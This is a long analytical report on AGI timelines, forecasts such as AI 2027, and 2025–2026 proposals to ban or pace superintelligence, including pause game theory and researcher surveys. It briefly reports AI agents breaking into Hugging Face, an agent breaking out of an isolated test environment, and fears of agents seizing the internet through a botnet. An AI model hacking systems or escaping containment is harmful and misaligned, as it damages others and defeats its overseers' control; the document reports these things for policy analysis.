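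The August forecast adds a simpler method that is easier to check. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months. He expects an Automated Coder when they are 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If AI now makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR found in a study, the date moves to spring 2029. If the gain doubles every ten months, it moves to early 2030. The weakest input is therefore the growth rate, which Kokotajlo takes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

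### How the predictions have held up

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. It considers the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. By December, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, although people still directed the research. The scenario's models were also good at hacking, and in July real OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

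The forecasts about China were less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' research and concentrates its chips at one huge site in 2026. The authors have seen no sign of this, but they were about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind. They also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs by now, but they think OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet secure even against current AI agents. They consider their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error.

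The blog Second Thoughts made a more serious complaint after an earlier review, in which the authors had put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It pointed out that, by the authors' own estimates, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. The authors replied in August that this figure looks so low partly because they now think AI was helping less in April 2025 than they had assumed. That explains some of the gap, but the complaint still matters because everything that happens in the scenario after 2026 depends on this speed-up. The forecast could be nearly right about test scores and revenue and still be years too early about superintelligence.

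### What an early date changes

A researcher's timeline for advanced AI affects their stance by changing how much safety work they think people can finish, which plans they consider worth starting and how much they value a delay.

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and their number grows by 25% a year. Over *n* years they do

1,000 × (1.25ⁿ − 1) / 0.25

researcher-years of work. If AGI is three years away, that is about 3,800. If it is ten years away, it is about 33,000, nearly nine times as much work in just over three times as long. More than half of the larger total comes in the last three years, when the field is biggest.

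Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a real AGI to study, and a year of work close to AGI may also be worth more than a year of work now. If work in the final year counts five times as much, the totals become about 10,000 for the shorter timeline and 63,000 for the longer one, and the advantage of the longer timeline falls from nearly nine times to about six. If only the final year counts, the seven extra years help only because the field grows. It reaches about 7,500 people by the end of the longer timeline, compared with about 1,600 by the end of the shorter one, which makes the longer timeline almost five times better.

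But people may not be able to use those last months well. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds its best evidence against Agent-4 when years of progress are happening in weeks and the model is already running much of the company. A committee also needs time to come to trust safety researchers, and hiring more of them can't shorten that time.

Timelines also determine which plans have time to work. Someone who expects AGI in three years has little reason to start a doctorate or found a new academic field, and may prefer to test current models or help a government write an emergency plan. Someone who expects it in 15 years can do any of these things, but should worry that work on today's models will be obsolete by then.

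Whether a delay is worth more on a short or a long timeline depends on how much each additional year of research reduces the risk. In the example, a one-year delay adds about 2,000 researcher-years if AGI would otherwise arrive in three years, and about 9,300 if it would arrive in ten. If every researcher-year reduces the risk equally, the delay is worth more on the longer timeline. But people tend to solve the easier problems first, so later work may achieve less. If each doubling of the total work reduces the risk by the same amount, the delay is worth about 1.7 times as much on the shorter timeline, because it increases the total by 51% instead of 28%. A short timeline also strengthens the case for pausing now, since a pause today would mostly stop harmless systems if AGI is decades away.

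### Planning for a broad range of dates

Ord thinks most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ord argues that well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that the experts' own ranges are broad. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual.

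Ord wants governments to do much more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are doing too little to prepare for it arriving late. By 2035, the leading companies could be different, China could have a strong chip industry, and voters could be much angrier. Safety researchers may have lost influence because their warnings seemed premature. A late arrival would also give slow projects time to grow. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

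A commenter on the essay agreed with Ord about the uncertainty but thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and argued that fewer people are prepared for an early arrival, which makes it more dangerous, so each person's work can achieve more. The commenter added that work aimed at the near future tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, while a slow project is worthless if AGI arrives before it is finished.

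Suppose one project helps only if AGI comes within five years and another helps only if it comes later. If the chance of AGI within five years is one in five, as Ord estimates, the first project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good given early AGI as the second would given later AGI. At even odds, it only has to do more good. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an early arrival is dangerous and neglected enough to make up that factor of four. The commenter has a good point about work that helps in both cases, since it doesn't need to pass this test. But some work, such as training new researchers, takes years however urgent it is, and a field in which everybody expected AGI in three years would never do it.

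Another commenter thought the community was badly prepared for short timelines in a different way. They argued that if AGI is near, alignment researchers probably won't finish in time, so more people should be trying to delay AGI.

Governments can prepare for AGI to arrive early without believing that it will. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends treating forecasts as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also suggests deciding in advance what evidence should change the plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. This approach suits institutions better than individuals, because a ministry can prepare for several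 dates at once, but a student deciding whether to start a doctorate has to commit to one choice.

### Early does not mean bad

You can't tell from someone's timelines whether they are optimistic about AGI. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he runs a company that is trying to build it. Kokotajlo also expected it soon, but he wants to delay it. Ege Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045, yet he co-founded Mechanize to hasten it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that transformative AI is probably about a decade away, that a ban on superintelligence is possible, and that he would immediately ban AI systems whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

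People also expect AGI late for reasons unrelated to danger. They may predict the same test scores as people who expect it sooner, but think the tests are poor evidence of progress towards AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. Or they may expect governments to intervene. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so somebody could accept all of them and still expect AGI much later because of a treaty.

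If AGI arrives soon, researchers will have less time for safety work, which is a good reason to think an early arrival is more dangerous. However, AGI that arrives soon will probably resemble the language models that researchers have been studying for years. AGI in 2045 might use methods that nobody has invented yet, and much of today's safety research might not apply to it.

### Whether short forecasts speed up the race

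A forecast that superintelligence is near could make it arrive sooner, by attracting investors or by persuading governments that they must beat their rivals. *AI 2027* seems especially likely to have this effect, because in its story a few months' lead in AI could decide who dominates the world. An official who believed the dates but not the AI takeover might conclude that America should build faster.

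AI 2027 disclaims any desire to hype AI and describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". It also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, which suggests that the scenario contained little that was new to companies and their investors. Many government officials had thought much less about superintelligence, so the scenario may have encouraged them to speed up AI development, even though that was not its purpose. But only governments could make every company slow down, and they are unlikely to do so for a danger they think is remote. Nobody has measured whether the scenario did more to push governments towards speeding up AI development or towards slowing it down.

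In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. As Axios describes it, governments would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The plan makes the authors' wishes much clearer, but it came out 15 months after *AI 2027*.

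Ord worries more about what will happen if 2027 passes without superintelligence. He writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, and that they may then dismiss everyone who warned about AI. One forum member thought the authors should have chosen a later year for this reason. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Despite the slower pace, Kokotajlo still had an audience in September 2026, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

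## The calls of 2025 and 2026 to prohibit or pace superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, six months after *AI 2027* appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute was also behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Within a year, more than a thousand people at the leading AI companies, including some chief executives, were asking for a milder measure they called pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it.

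### A ban with two conditions

The signatories of the 2025 statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute. Because the ban could end, people who hope for aligned superintelligence could sign alongside people who never want anyone to build it.

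The statement's second condition goes further than MIRI's draft treaty, whose suggested tests for ending a halt mostly concern safety. Developers would need the public's support even if they had solved alignment. This would address Häggström's complaint that Bostrom had said nothing about consent.

Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists other early signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures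 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The total later reached about 134,000.

Bannon and Rice could agree on one sentence partly because it does not define superintelligence precisely enough for a court or specify who would enforce the ban. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, replies that lawyers and experts can work out definitions once there is political will for a ban. Many laws are made that way, but people who agree on a principle may disagree when the details are drafted. A limit on training runs as low as MIRI's would affect many more companies than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

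Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies to sign, and none did. Someone at a top company told Tegmark that he would have signed but feared the effect on his career. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to what people inside the companies believe.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks the statement exposed a split in the AI safety community. People in his "Camp A" want to race to superintelligence "safely". They believe that capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. People in "Camp B" don't want anyone to race, because they think superintelligence could escape control, kill everyone or leave humans powerless. Members of both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which didn't propose any policy for them to disagree about.

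According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. A drug company has to run trials and convince independent experts before it can sell a drug. Camp B would apply the same rule to superintelligence but would welcome controllable AI tools for science and medicine. Tegmark hopes this distinction will replace the cruder question of whether somebody is for or against AI.

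This division improves on "doomer" and "accelerationist", but it leaves out many people in between. Bostrom would like to reach AGI quickly and then pause before superintelligence. Tom, who joined an AI company because he expects some developers to keep going during a pause, might happily support one that bound everybody. In a forum poll of 39 people, about half wanted a pause triggered by a particular event or some other regulation.

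The link between camps and policies also weakened in 2026, when Dario Amodei asked for binding legislation while his company continued to build frontier models. Tegmark can answer that Amodei, who rejects a halt, is still racing. But a law that allowed racing only under strict conditions could differ little in practice from a ban with conditions for lifting it, depending on how hard the conditions were to meet.

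### Employees ask for the option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement from inside the AI companies. Its signatories warn that the leading developers believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They want the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

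The signatories argue that society may need the option to slow AI development to gain time, and that competition stops any single company or country from doing so alone. They are not yet asking anyone to slow down. At launch, 1,134 employees had signed. By September there were 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

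Marta and Tom could both sign this. They disagree about whether a pause would bind everybody, and tools for detecting secret training runs would make it more likely that it would. Marta would expect to use the tools soon, whereas Tom might want them only as insurance. A signature therefore shows that someone takes the danger seriously enough to prepare for a slowdown, but not that they want one now.

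Signatories added personal comments, many of which express both hope and fear. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, expects enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases and a better understanding of the universe, but only if people build the tools before they need them. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thinks humanity must coordinate to survive. Sutskever supports unprecedented measures but warns that they have to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

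Schulman also signed to help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows everyone else is worried. Companies that each privately want to slow down may keep racing because each assumes the others won't stop. Grace's game had the same structure at moderate levels of risk, where each country did best by copying its rival. Signatures can change what rivals expect of each other, although they are much weaker evidence than inspections would be.

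### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *The AI Tipping Point*, a TIME cover story, Perrigo (2026) wrote that the resignation had drawn public attention to AI safety, and asked whether companies and governments could agree to act.

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He gave two reasons, and the resignation was not one of them. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars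 in damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could barely act on their own, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He says current models offer alignment researchers an almost endless supply of valuable material. If slowing down gave researchers even one or two more years before models became critically capable, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

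Belrose made a similar point about research in the 2023 debate, and it has some merit. But governments could also have used a pause to work on inspection methods and international agreements, which the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say the world still lacks. These take years to develop, no matter how capable models are.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

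### The November plan and Anthropic's delay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider pacing of the frontier. The government would be able to block a dangerous model from being trained, used inside a company, or released to the public. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally.

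Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. People and older models could continue the research in the meantime, so the wait would slow progress without stopping it.

Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He defends the company's strategy of a "race to the top", in which good safety practices help a company recruit. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that this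 works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Anthropic took some steps before any law required them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the main stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if its safety and security were not good enough. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

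*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial cost. The safety benefit is a separate question, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much time the delay would give the world.

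They estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so short because Anthropic continues its other research while the training run waits. A 14-day wait for every new model would do more, because the waits would add up. Lifland gives these medians, which he says are highly uncertain:

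| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Marta thinks each month of delay removes about 0.08 percentage points of risk. At that rate, the two or three days gained from Anthropic's training delay are worth less than 0.01 points, while delaying full automation by two months is worth about 0.17. Time just before AI research is automated may be worth more, since researchers would have better models to study. But the best argument for the training delay is that it gave Anthropic time to fix those 18,000 security problems, because a thief who copied the company's best model could undo much larger delays.

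METR also reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. Anthropic has promised to delay development if that speedup reaches a factor of two, unless a competitor is about to catch up. Because its rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, Anthropic may never have to delay, so Amodei has good reason to want a rule that binds them too.

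### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

In 2023 Sam Altman argued that it would be safest to build AGI soon. By September 2026 he was telling the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of AI.

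The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. In September, after an AI agent broke out of an isolated test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

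The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that nearly everything a modern model can do draws on intelligence it gained by learning to predict text. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors how far the company has got.

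Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's scores and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected to using loss as a limit because loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving a model's text prediction and use more reinforcement learning to make the model better at coding and science.

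Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same underlying perplexity still improved over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best downloadable models. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, two years under a cap would yield about one year of normal progress, with a statistical range of about eight to eighteen months. The cap might slow progress less than this, because companies would probably spend more on methods it didn't restrict. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies.

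Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several. It can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, so regulators would have more warning than if they tested only finished models.

### What would start and end a slowdown

The proposals differ as much in procedure as in how long a slowdown would last. The table also includes Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who want a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

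| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | How others check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | nothing further; the ban would start at once | not specified | not specified | scientific consensus and public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | not specified | the US and other governments | tools that experts have yet to develop | not specified |
| Amodei | a significantly stronger model, or an unacceptable risk | a US government agency | independent tests and evaluators inside companies | 60–90 days, unless the agency extends the wait; a block lasts while the risk does |
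| OpenAI | a model reaching an agreed limit | AI companies, with society deciding how far to go | not specified | proof of adequate safeguards |
| Lifland | nothing further; the pause would start at once | the United States, then China too | inspections under an international deal | high confidence in safety, or China's refusal to stop racing |

Amodei's waiting period ends by itself, even if researchers learn nothing from it. Under the other plans that specify an ending, somebody has to show that it is safe to continue, apart from Lifland's exception for a Chinese refusal. If alignment proves harder than developers hope, waiting periods would delay a dangerous system by months, while a demand for proof could delay it by decades. If alignment is easy but hard to prove, the same demand could hold back a safe and useful system for just as long.

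Amodei would also let the government block models, which covers some cases that a fixed wait would miss. Lifland supports that power but expects endless disputes over how dangerous a particular model is. He would rather start by limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than safety, but the limit would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

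### How long a verified pause could hold

Any international pause has to last long enough to be useful and give each country time to respond if another cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The pause starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

If only the leader stops, the follower catches up more slowly than its six-month lag suggests, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap in capabilities, and *δ* the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Writing *u* for *δG*/*a*, the time the follower needs to catch up is longer than the leader's original lead by a factor of

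(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

If copying accounts for 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is about 4 and the factor is about 2, so the leader could stop for a year before losing a six-month lead. This supports the case for one country pausing alone, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. If the share is smaller than Gan assumes, the leader would lose its lead sooner.

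Now suppose both countries agree to stop. Each would be better off if both complied than if both raced, but each would gain most by cheating while the other complied. In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a cheat in time, and the other country then resumes development, cheating doesn't pay when

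3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32%. A country can be deterred by quite a poor inspection system, though at that level about two out of three attempts to cheat would still succeed.

The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their computing power every six months, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would have to search increasingly hard to keep the same 32% chance of catching it in time. Enough inspection would lower each country's payoff by 0.86 units at the start and by 1.5 units after 18.9 months. A country gains only 1.5 units by complying (2.5 − 1.0), so neither would then have a reason to renew the agreement.

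If both countries also did the same verified safety research, the agreement could hold for 25.5 months. Without that research, halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the baseline agreement to work. This supports the warning that a deal with China could become harder to reach as China builds more chips.

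All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, Marta's ten years or the decades that MIRI thinks may be necessary. But the limit comes from the growth in computing power. If the agreement also stopped countries from adding chips, the time to catch up would stop shrinking and the overhang at the end of the pause would be smaller. Cheaper inspections would help too, and governments could start developing them now, as the July signatories asked.

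The exact dates deserve little confidence. Gan invented the values that countries place on survival and power, and the cost of inspections, because no evidence exists for them. Gan also assumes that overtaking the other country during the pause is decisive. In the model's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader temporarily, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only the final lead counts, the temptation to cheat is smaller than Gan's payoffs imply.

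The estimated benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme. If both countries race, the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, based partly on the AI Futures Project's own pessimistic judgements. A two-year mutual pause lowers this to 7% if the first country can end that danger, but only to 79% if it cannot, because the less careful country still finishes its own system. A pause may therefore achieve almost nothing unless countries also agree on how to develop AI safely afterwards.

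### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. Large companies can usually afford risk assessments and outside tests more easily than new competitors can, so rules written by Anthropic might protect it from competition. Amodei had acknowledged in September that his support for regulation brought such accusations.

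His proposal includes terms that a company seeking protection would probably avoid. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. The waiting period would also be hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

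Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. The cost of testing could discourage new frontier developers, and tighter controls on chip exports, which Amodei also supports, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But a policy can benefit a company and still reduce a real danger. Legislators could apply the expensive requirements only to the most capable models and choose evaluators the companies do not pay.

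### How the plans look from China

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American chips out of Chinese hands, and he says pacing need not sacrifice America's lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the purpose of slowing down was to keep China behind permanently, since a mutual pause that froze capabilities would also preserve the American lead.

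Amodei could reply that an AI nobody controls would threaten China as well. In Gan's model, the follower gains as much as the leader from a pause, but only because Gan assumes the two countries would have equal shares of power if they raced and both survived. A Chinese government that expected to overtake the United States would see less to gain from a pause. It would probably want something in return, such as access to chips for medical or commercial AI, and every chip it received would leave inspectors less time to catch a secret programme.

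### People who want a full halt

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, and he objected, "You need to stop the car!" After the second essay, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He suggests assuming that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because people and older models would keep working during each wait.

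Lifland has a similar objection but welcomes the waiting periods as practice for longer ones. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down for that long would require an international deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research immediately, partly to convince China that it is serious. If China refused to stop racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This condition makes his pause less risky than an unconditional one, but China would also know that refusing would end the pause.

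Some readers thought the critics were underestimating what Anthropic had done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than a few days' delay, because people would do more safety work before dangerous systems arrive.

Amodei and Häggström disagree about whether slowing AI development would help researchers understand its dangers. Amodei thinks researchers learn how to make AI safe by building and studying increasingly capable models. Häggström thinks this process could lead to catastrophe before researchers understand enough to see it coming.

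## What researchers say in surveys

People who publish essays about pacing AI, such as Amodei and Häggström, may not be typical of their field, and surveys are one way to check. But nobody has a full list of existential-risk researchers to sample at random, so pollsters have questioned whoever they could reach through fellowships, conferences and forums, and most of their samples are small.

### Whether to build AGI at all

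For the survey of 111 AI experts, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. The few safety researchers among them came mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey. Field asked when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers: as fast as possible, "soon, but not as fast as possible", "eventually, but not soon", and never.

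Of the safety researchers, 75% chose "eventually", 25% chose "soon" and none chose "never". Field's chart shows ten people in this group, but ten people cannot split 75 to 25. The percentages for all the groups fit a total of 86 answers, eight from safety researchers, so probably six of them chose "eventually" and two chose "soon". About six people in the whole survey would never build AGI, and they all worked in universities or industry.

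The safety researchers' answers fit the hopes that Soares and Bostrom have expressed, especially since Field's AGI would be better at science than the best human scientists. But there were only eight of them, and if one safety researcher in ten wanted nobody ever to build AGI, a random group of eight would still include nobody with that view about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Two forum polls from 2025 gave respondents more options. For *polls on de accelerating ai*, 39 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum placed themselves on a 21-point scale from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Five chose never building AGI, ten wanted some kind of pause now, and eight wanted a pause if a particular event occurred. Twelve preferred other regulation, two were neutral, and two wanted to speed up AI at a safer American company.

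In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 LessWrong readers voted for or against each position separately. They strongly opposed never building AGI and only moderately supported a decades-long shutdown, which is close to what MIRI wants.

Anyone who happened to see these polls could vote. One forum reader noticed that no large donor and nobody from the biggest funder had taken part in the Effective Altruism Forum's poll, so it provides little evidence about the views of the people with the most money and influence. The poll may also leave out people who reject AGI altogether. The same reader no longer identified as an effective altruist, because most of the movement's money and power seemed to be behind a race to superintelligence.

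### How fast AI should progress

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The respondents included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one.

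One critic suspected that the survey had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their research and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Most were therefore real researchers, but they may not be typical, since people who read these forums may be unusually keen on a pause.

The statement also combined a pause with a dramatic slowdown and did not specify who would have to stop. Of all the policies in their poll, LessWrong's voters gave the most support to pausing immediately if the whole world did so, and almost none to a pause by one country. On the Effective Altruism Forum's scale, those two positions were at 18 and 19 out of 21. A scale from fast to slow therefore does not show the main disagreement between Marta and Tom, which is about whether everyone would obey a pause.

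Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Tom could answer "slower" and still oppose a pause.

Only 5% of the AI researchers chose "much slower", while 30% chose "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Among AI researchers in general, therefore, about as many wanted faster progress as slower, and few wanted a slowdown as drastic as the one most of AE Studio's respondents supported.

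### What alignment researchers think their colleagues believe

AE Studio asked people for their own views and then asked them to guess what the alignment community believed. Most saw alignment and capabilities research as compatible but expected their colleagues to disagree. Most also thought AGI was unlikely within five years but believed most of their colleagues expected it by then.

A researcher can support a slowdown and still consider alignment and capabilities research compatible. For example, they might think that a method such as RLHF makes models both safer and more useful, but want companies to train new models less often. AE Studio's explanation was that capabilities were advancing so quickly that alignment research could hardly speed them up further. That is a guess, and some respondents may have meant only that they needed capable models to study.

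If alignment researchers do misjudge each other, they may find it harder to coordinate, which is the problem Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would ease. But the 125 people who answered may have been unusual, in which case their guesses about the wider community could have been right.

### How dangerous AGI is and when it will arrive

The most senior sample comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

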